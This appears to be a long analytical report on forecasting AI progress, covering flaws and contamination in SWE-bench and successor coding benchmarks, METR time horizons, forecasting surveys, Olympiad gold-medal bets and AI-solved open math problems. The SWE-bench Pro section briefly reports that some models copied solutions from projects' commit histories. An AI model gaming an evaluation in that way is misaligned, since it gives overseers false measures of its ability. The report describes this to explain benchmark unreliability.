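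Many of SWE-bench's tests were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that some were so specific that they rejected correct fixes, and that some issue descriptions were too vague to show what the tests required. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it published 500 that passed. Some of these still had errors. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10%, which would limit scores to 90 to 95%.

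The highest achievable score on SWE-bench Verified was probably below 100%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue description did not include, so a correct fix with a different function name would fail. In another, the tests covered three separate issues, only one of which was in the description.

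That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, even if the problems OpenAI didn't audit had no flaws. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of 87% for the start of 2026 was above that limit.

The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement. If the flawed problems were impossible to solve, failures on the remaining problems fell by more than two-thirds over that period, from 8.7% to 2.7% of the benchmark, even though the rise in the score looks like a slowdown.

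GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one referred to a parameter it had memorized from a later version of the software. To look for more memorization, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the issue for at least some problems, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

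This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much that raised their scores. An Anthropic model later scored 93.6%, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 flawed problems, either because it remembered the fix or guessed what the tests required, or because some of the problems were more solvable than the auditors thought.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. It had a commercial reason, since Anthropic's models had held the record for most of the benchmark's history, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). But OpenAI published its examples, which include some from its own model.

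The benchmark failed some good code, but it also passed some code that maintainers rejected as not good enough in METR's review. That review covered only 95 of the 500 issues, from three of the 12 projects. The two kinds of error don't cancel in any predictable way.

The benchmark's record has a break at 12 February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, test environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI's default graph now shows only results from after the change.

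### Harder successors

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The benchmark, from Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that the pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, less than five months after recommending it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, which would put the ceiling between 76% and 85%. The record of 80.3% is already in that range. OpenAI's estimate doesn't directly imply a ceiling of 70%, because some of the broken tasks have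 weak tests that accept wrong solutions. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, avoids some of these problems by having open-source maintainers write tasks for their own projects. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers took part, spending over 40 hours on each task, and solutions are graded on whether the maintainers would merge them. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the remaining criteria.

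Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version on 27 October, only a few months after the first. The tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more essential requirements, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. Many of the new requirements concern things a careful programmer would infer without being told, such as fixing the same bug in a second place. Cognition tested eight models on both versions:

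| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

All eight models scored within 11 points of each other on the older version, even though their scores were far below the maximum. On the new version, their scores span 28 points. Version 1.1's main set has 100 tasks, so Akhtar and colleagues' default index for these models would be about 0.90, which is in the very high category, even though the top score is only 55%.

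Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth. Cognition made SWE-2 by post-training Kimi K3, and it scored about six points higher than Kimi K3 on both versions of the benchmark. The improvement from post-training therefore carried over to the harder tasks, and SWE-2's low score seems to come mostly from Kimi K3.

The current record is a little higher. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

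### Forecasting a score on an aging benchmark

A late score can be easy to forecast and still reveal little about ability. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports results for two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests models on tasks in a computer's command line:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
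| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |

All six models scored within three points of 90% on the older version. Knowing this would not have helped predict that GPT-6 Astra, which scored lower than SWE-2 on the older version, would score more than twice as high on the newer one. The models' rankings on the two versions are somewhat related, with a rank correlation of 0.54, but with only six models that is a weak connection.

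A benchmark can also fall out of use before a forecasting question about it closes. OpenAI withdrew from SWE-bench Verified 18 months after its launch, and retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro less than five months after making it. A question that closes in two years may depend on a score that the leading labs no longer publish. If nobody tests the newest models, the question resolves on the last recorded score, as though progress had stopped. Question writers can avoid this by specifying in advance who has to run the test and what happens if its makers or the labs abandon it.

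When a harder test replaces an older one, their scores don't form a continuous series. The best FrontierCode score was 54.6% on version 1.1, then 45.5% and later 49.1% on version 2.0, a drop that could be mistaken for models getting worse. No fixed correction can fix this, because Claude Opus 5.5 scored 9 points lower on version 2.0 than on version 1.1, while SWE-2 scored 26 points lower. Putting both versions on a common scale, as Ho and colleagues do, works better but requires several models with scores on both. Time-horizon estimates have a related problem, because their error bars widen as models outgrow the available tasks.

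*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the items. These records would help forecasters, especially the second score, because it would have a known and higher ceiling. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) announced that Epoch AI had started to rate benchmarks as verified, flawed or lacking enough information. Epoch AI rates SWE-bench Verified as flawed, and its *FrontierCode 1.1* carries the label "Not enough info".

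### When saturation means mastery

Sometimes a benchmark saturates because models have learned to do what it tests. Akhtar and colleagues stress that this is a good outcome, and that saturation is a problem only when it hides differences that matter. In the original paper on the MATH problems, the best model, a version of GPT-2, solved 6.9% of them. By the time of the 2026 study, o3 had solved 99.2% of MATH-500. Contamination of this benchmark is documented, so part of the score may come from memorization. But models have since solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, so leaked answers are probably not the main reason they succeed on much easier problems.

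A forecaster who asked in 2021 whether AI would learn to solve competition problems of this kind got an answer when the benchmark saturated. That answer holds even though the benchmark can no longer rank the top five models.

The case for mastery is weaker in programming because the harder tests don't confirm it as strongly. Models can probably fix nearly all of the fairly tested issues in SWE-bench Verified, a real ability they lacked in 2023. But the generation of models that made the benchmark obsolete scores about half or less when maintainers set the standard. A forecaster who treats a saturated score as mastery therefore has to define the skill as narrowly as the test does, which here means writing a patch for a described issue in one of 12 well-known Python projects.

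## Forecasting records: how well people predicted benchmark scores

Forecasters have been publishing dated predictions of benchmark scores for about five years, and some of the earliest were far too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the MATH benchmark, paid the forecasting platform Hypermind to collect predictions of the best scores on four tests in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on MATH. Hypermind's forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025, but the best score reached 50.3% by June 2022. On MMLU they expected 57.1% by June 2022, and the best model scored 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. On the other two tests, both of computer vision, the forecasters missed by two and four points.

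The MATH score came from a single model, Minerva, which Google published on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of far too low.

Steinhardt then registered personal forecasts for June 2023, which held up well. The MATH score reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) ranks the Metaculus crowd about level with those forecasts and Hypermind last, because its MMLU forecast was again far too low. It ranks XPT, a 2022 tournament for AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records on general questions), between them. In XPT's first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would pass 55% by 2024. It passed 55%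 a year early, although by then the superforecasters had raised their forecasts in the final round.

### The 2025 survey

The most detailed record comes from a survey that AI Digest, a website about AI progress, opened in December 2024. It asked people to predict what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, which analyzed the results, 421 people took part, most through AI Digest's posts on X and its monthly newsletter. Among participants, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

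The table gives the median of the respondents' median forecasts. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which changed some of the starting values.

| Benchmark | Starting score (after o3) | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
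| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. A forecast of no change from the scores after o3 would have missed by 30 points, so the respondents foresaw most of the improvement.

An error of a few points can still be large compared with the actual change in a score. The median respondent expected the SWE-bench Verified score to rise 16 points after o3, but it rose 9. The forecast was therefore off by 7 points, only slightly better than predicting no change. Respondents argued that reasoning models were well suited to the tasks, that labs were optimizing for this benchmark, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and doubted that faulty tasks explained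 the shortfall, but OpenAI's later audit suggests that such tasks may have contributed by limiting the achievable score.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath also looks less impressive because it combined two errors that largely canceled. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people who answered before o3 and 275 who answered after. The earlier group's median was about 30% below the final score, and the later group's was about 10% above it. Pooling the groups gave 40%. The starting and final scores also came from different testers. OpenAI measured the starting score of 24% itself, while Epoch AI's testing determined the final score. Epoch AI's own highest figure for o3 was about 18.7%.

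### Why respondents missed on Cybench

The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, by 20 points. Its tasks come from competitions in which professionals look for security flaws in programs. A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI found two main reasons the forecasts were low.

Some respondents argued that the tasks were hard instead of extrapolating from existing scores. Difficulty alone is a poor basis for a forecast, because scores on a hard benchmark can still rise quickly. Others expected labs to withhold high scores. A lab might do so because a strong result on a hacking test suggests that its model could help attackers, which invites scrutiny. Anthropic did publish a high score for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic had set up, out of 40 in the full benchmark.

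With so few tasks, the 20-point miss amounts to only about eight problems, but that is still too many to put down to chance.

The second reason involves forecasting a company's behavior as well as a model's ability. The question was about the best published score, so a respondent could have predicted the models' hacking ability correctly and still given a low number.

### What counts as the best score

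The RE-Bench score depended even more on who ran the test. The benchmark has seven problems, such as making a piece of code run faster, and scales each result so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong human solution gets 1. The final score of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. Its overall score would have been 1.04 if it had averaged 0.8 on the other two, or 1.24 if it had averaged 1.5.

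Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, but neither had a result on the benchmark. The forecast of 1.1 was very close to the best recorded score, but may have been below the best score any model could have achieved. Some respondents predicted more than 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven problems, apparently because they had not looked at those maximums.

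OSWorld changed while the forecasts were open. Its makers revised most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks use live web data. The survey's organizers first recorded a final score of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error.

Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and a little over a third did so for each benchmark. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, with a low of 70% for Cybench and a high of 87% for SWE-bench Verified. For the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 58% of the ranges contained the outcome. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion a year and the outcome was $30.4 billion, even though revenue is a sum over millions of purchases and so looks easy to extrapolate. Part of the error came from an outdated starting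 figure, but revenue also grew nearly fivefold, while many respondents assumed it would double or triple.

### Questions that OpenAI settled

The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous abilities in its models. Like benchmark questions, these depend on what models can do, but OpenAI decides the answer.

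| Risk area | Change in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None |

For the three questions with an answer, the median probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Nearly all of the difference comes from the weapons question, and three questions are too few to rank anyone's skill.

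On that question, many respondents thought models would struggle to help an expert devise a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But under OpenAI's definition, a model could also reach the high level by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Respondents underestimated how soon a model would do that.

The persuasion question got no answer because OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework in April 2025. Knowing how persuasive models were would not have helped a forecaster. Forecasters could have put some probability on the removal, but the question had no option for it.

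### How METR measures a time horizon

By 2026 much of the forecasting had moved from percentage scores to the time horizon, which has no ceiling at 100%. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) as a way to express AI ability in human terms.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays experienced programmers and security specialists to attempt each task, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

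P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and the fit determines h and β. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With a β of 0.5, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of about 1.8 hours.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

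The estimates are quite uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that the suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks alone often makes the estimates uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and could double the 80% horizons.

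The human times are another source of error because METR leaves out people's failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. A forecaster can therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any one value on it.

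Even if time horizons grow at a steady rate, the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete may not. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

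### Cotra's forecast and its revision

Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who had come third in the 2025 survey, made new predictions in January 2026. The longest measured horizon at the time was 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a few hours because recent growth might have been faster.

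Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged this forecast much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months, so the estimate alone could not show whether the trend had sped up.

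Cotra relied more on the individual tasks. The suite had 19 tasks expected to take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, but doubted that the staff of METR, which Cotra had by then joined, could write long enough tasks in time to measure it.

Long tasks also posed a conceptual difficulty. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split between people, but a team can usually divide up a month of programming. If AI agents can do the same, a model that reliably finishes two-week tasks might be able to handle much longer projects without further improvement, and its time horizon would rise sharply. Cotra thought this would probably not fully work, because dividing up a project well is itself a long task.

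AI also progressed faster overall than Cotra had forecast in January on concrete tasks such as playing video games and making short films. In the August review for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra estimated that AI was reaching these tasks 30 to 50% faster than predicted. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of the forecast, while progress in video and event planning was roughly on schedule.

### Checking the forecasts against a simple trend

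Forecasts of time horizons can be compared directly with extrapolation, which needs only a starting value and a doubling time. The table shows the time horizons that different choices imply for the end of December 2026, starting from the release of either model.

| Doubling time | From Claude Opus 4.5 (4.8 hours) | From Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 17 hours | 36 hours |
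| 5 months | 29 hours | 55 hours |
| 4 months | 46 hours | 81 hours |
| 3.6 months | 59 hours | 100 hours |

Cotra's first forecast was close to the slow trend from the older model, and the second was close to the fast trend from the newer one. Starting from a model released less than three months later changes the forecast more than shortening the doubling time from 7 months to 5 does.

The latest measurements come from METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). METR had added much longer tasks to the suite by then. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

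If a work week means 40 hours, the result is well above Cotra's January median and about equal to the 80th percentile. The revised guess of more than 100 hours looks a little high but could still prove right. GPT-6 Astra dates from early September, and if the figure doubles every 3.6 months, 40 hours then would become roughly 85 by the end of December.

The simple trend was more accurate than either forecast. Doubling Claude Opus 4.6's result every four months gives almost exactly 40 hours for a model released in early September. The match is partly luck, since the tasks had changed and "about a work week" is a rough figure. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5 would have given only 24 hours.

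Other forecasters who worked from the recent trend also did fairly well. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth means a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as METR's figure in November. The post also forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, had assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that they shortened this to 4 and 4.5 months after seeing the new data.

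In April, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used models' general capability scores to predict a horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The fit to 14 earlier reasoning models was extremely close. When METR added Mythos a month later, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so the prediction was at the limit of what METR could check.

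The November update also included open-ended work, on which the models did much worse. METR had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecast based on the trend in programming tasks would not have predicted this.

### Forecasts still open

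The 2026 edition of the AI Digest survey closed on 25 January, and the outcomes will be known after 31 December. In one question, forecasters predict the doubling time of the time horizon among the leading models, rather than a horizon in hours. Probabilities are widely spread in a copy of this question on the prediction market Manifold, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*: 18% for less than 3 months, 18% for 3 to 3.5, 17% for 3.5 to 4, 17% for 4 to 4.5, and the rest for longer doubling times.

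The rules allow METR to replace its tasks, as long as the new suite is a clear successor and tasks of the same length are about equally difficult. Somebody will have to decide whether the November suite meets these conditions. If it does not, the question will have to be resolved with the earlier suite, which METR considers unreliable for horizons above 16 hours and which is too easy to measure GPT-6 Astra.

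Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked a panel to predict the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR added its result for Mythos on 8 May, when the survey was almost over, so most of the panel had probably answered without it. This makes the medians hard to interpret, as o3's release did during the 2025 survey.

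### When a question fails to resolve

Metaculus asked a four-part question about the best benchmark scores before September 2026, and 143 people took part. It annulled the part on FrontierMath's hardest tier but kept the other three, on ARC-AGI-2, OSWorld Verified and the Vals Index. The question page gives no reason for the annulment. A lack of results is very unlikely to have been the cause, because Claude Fable 5 already had a score on that tier by June.

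Annulling a question removes it from every forecaster's record, which may bias the record as well as shrink it. Tests tend to break when models improve unexpectedly fast, because that is when people find faulty items or need to change the tasks. Forecasters' worst misses may therefore be more likely than their successes to be removed.

Other questions resolve but leave room for dispute about what the score means. For the MATH question, the dispute was over calculator use. In August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%, almost 15 points above the June record. One of the people behind the forecasts argued that this result should not count, because a short script can try every possible answer to some competition problems. Another forecaster could find no rule against running code in the text of the Metaculus question.

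Two groups of forecasters differed widely on the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025. The median forecast was 40% in the AI Digest survey and 65.7% in a small early group on Metaculus. The outcome for the survey was 40.7%, while somebody mentioned a result of 49% on the Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which drew 293 forecasters. Both figures are below 52%, the lower quartile of the early Metaculus forecasts. The early forecasters might have moved closer later in the year, so this comparison doesn't establish that one platform is better than the other.

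### How much the record supports

In the 2025 survey, the median forecast a year ahead was within about 13 points on every benchmark except Cybench. That is accurate enough to be useful when scores are rising by 40 points a year. But five benchmarks in one year are a small sample, and the errors are not independent, because the same labs train the models tested on all five and the scores tend to rise together. If the errors on each pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.5, the five would provide as much information about forecasters' average bias as 1.7 independent results.

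Forecasting records also depend on when major models happen to appear. The record of Hypermind's forecasters would have looked very different if Minerva had come out in July 2022, and respondents to the 2025 survey were lucky that most of them answered after seeing o3. Another surprise of that size later in 2025 could have left several of the survey's median forecasts far off at once.

The respondents had chosen to take part, and most followed a publication about AI progress. That probably helped them, since people who pay less attention might have expected much smaller gains. The survey can't show how well a random sample of AI researchers would have done. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

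It is also unclear how much human judgment added to extrapolation. For SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues' statistical forecast for the start of 2026 was 87% and the survey's median was 88%, so both were too high by about the same amount. FrontierMath had no trend to extrapolate before o3, but respondents still expected a large rise from 2%.

One of Cotra's January predictions was that the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index would be 169 at the end of 2026. This followed the trend almost exactly, since the best score was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September, which puts the best score on course for about 170.

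## Case reports: contest results and solved problems

A forecast of 169 on Epoch AI's index can be off by a point and still be good. A milestone is either reached or not, but some milestones are more like scores than others. Winning a gold medal at a contest requires enough points across several problems, while a perfect score requires full marks on every problem. If the milestone is solving any problem from a long list, many separate attempts could achieve it. Solving one named problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, requires one particular proof, so its date should be the hardest to predict.

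### Forecasts of an Olympiad gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum of 42. The organizers set the medal cutoffs after marking, so that about one contestant in twelve gets gold.

In late 2021 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) from 2022 to 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records forecasts of 8% from Christiano and at least 16% from Yudkowsky. Christiano also gave about 20% to a bronze or silver and 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, and wrote that there was almost no trend to extrapolate. They agreed to score the forecasts by the ratio of the probabilities they had given to the actual outcome. A gold would give Yudkowsky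 one bit of credit, since 16% is twice 8%, while no gold would give Christiano only about an eighth of a bit, since 92% is only slightly more than 84%.

The 2022 XPT tournament asked about the same achievement. Its superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to what eventually happened and its domain experts gave 8.6%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Traders on Manifold were much more optimistic. One reported in a comment on Christiano's post that they had bet the price down from 58% to 40%. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45% on 12 July 2025, three days before that year's contest.

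Later that month, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35, the minimum for a gold medal. The Manifold market resolved yes, with Christiano's agreement.

| Forecaster | Date | Probability of gold | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 2022 | 8% | 0.85 |
| XPT domain experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | 2022 | 16% | 0.71 |
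| Manifold traders, after the bet | 2022 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Manifold traders | July 2025 | 45% | 0.30 |

A single event can't show that the traders were more skilled, and the forecasts are not quite comparable. Traders argued for years about whether the AI had to exist before the 2025 contest or only by the end of that year, and this dispute may have held the price down in July.

Both XPT groups gave the Olympiad result a lower probability than any of the three benchmark results in the same tournament. Superforecasters gave a 9.3% probability to the score that models reached on MATH, 7.2% to the score on MMLU and 20.1% to the score on QuALITY, a reading test. Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly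 because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule would have given an AI gold medal no chance, so a method can have a good average record and still fail on the milestone that people care about most.

Metaculus had a stricter question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*. In October 2024 the forecasters' median was July 2026, with an interquartile range of March 2025 to October 2028. After two AI systems achieved gold-level scores in 2025, the estimate was 15 August 2026. It had hardly changed because neither system was open source.

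### How a medal line turns points into a yes or no

Google DeepMind's systems had come within a point of gold a year earlier, scoring 28 in July 2024, when the gold line was 29. By the next contest, the best AI score had risen by seven points, the value of one problem, and the answer to the forecasting question had changed from no to yes.

The gold-medal cutoff also changes from year to year. It was 34 in 2022, 32 in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, so a score of 32 would have won gold in 2023 and 2024 but silver in 2022 and 2025. A forecast of the AI's medal therefore depends on both its score and how hard the human contestants find the problems.

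Suppose that an AI has a 95% chance of solving each of the two easiest problems and an 80% chance of solving each of the two middle ones, and gets no partial credit. The table shows how its chance of winning the medal depends on its chance of solving the two hardest.

| Chance on each of the two hardest problems | Expected score | At least 28 points | At least 35 points | All 42 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
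| 30% | 28.7 | 76% | 33% | 5% |
| 50% | 31.5 | 86% | 52% | 14% |
| 80% | 35.7 | 96% | 78% | 37% |

In the first row, raising the gold cutoff from 28 to 35 cuts the same AI's chance of gold by more than half. The expected score in the second row is less than three points higher, but the chance of passing the higher cutoff is 19 percentage points higher. The last column shows why a perfect score is much harder to forecast, even though it comes from the same six problems.

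Christiano raised the forecast after looking at old contest papers, because some years have several problems that suit a machine and the AI would get four tries. An AI with a 10% chance of gold each year would have a 34% chance of winning at least one in four independent contests.

AFP reported in July 2026 that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores at that year's contest. The first gold-level results had come a year earlier, when neither OpenAI's system nor Google DeepMind's solved the sixth problem.

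Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem. This had therefore not happened by the end of 2025, but it nearly did in 2024, when Google DeepMind's AI solved the sixth problem, which only five human contestants solved. Under Christiano's rule, the third problem counted as the hardest if it was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra, as was the case that year, and the AI failed to solve the third.

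### Counting solved problems

Open problems are usually harder to forecast than contests because nobody knows whether a solution is within reach, but a long list of them can still be solved at a fairly steady rate. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that about half of the notable conjectures on Wikipedia are resolved within 100 years, which corresponds to 0.7% a year.

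Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 have been resolved in the past six months, by AI or by people with heavy AI assistance. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The rates here are resolutions per open problem per year:

| Rank | Resolved 1975–2025 | Yearly rate | Resolved since May 2026 | Yearly rate |
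|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% |

At the old rate, the expected number of solutions from the top 100 in six months would have been about 0.5. A few mistaken proofs would make little difference to a gap this large. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October, contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, and that the company retracted three papers and revised 14 within a day.

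A high rate makes the number of solutions much easier to predict than their identity. The next table shows what two rates imply for a period of six months, if every problem has the same chance and they are independent:

| Yearly rate per problem | One named problem | At least one of ten | Expected number out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.5 |
| 60% | 26% | 95% | 26 |

Even at the new rate, any one named problem will probably stay open, but at least one problem on a list of ten is nearly certain to be solved. The weak assumption in this estimate is that problems are solved independently. A lab may release solutions to hundreds of problems at once, so the count for any half-year depends heavily on whether it includes such a release.

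### What earlier scores would have suggested

FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers, was the most relevant benchmark before the wave of solutions, and by June 2026 models could solve most of its hardest tier. Epoch AI also keeps a list of research problems that nobody has solved, chosen so that programs called verifiers can check any proposed solution (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath*). Scores on such a list start at zero whatever the models can do, because it includes only unsolved problems.

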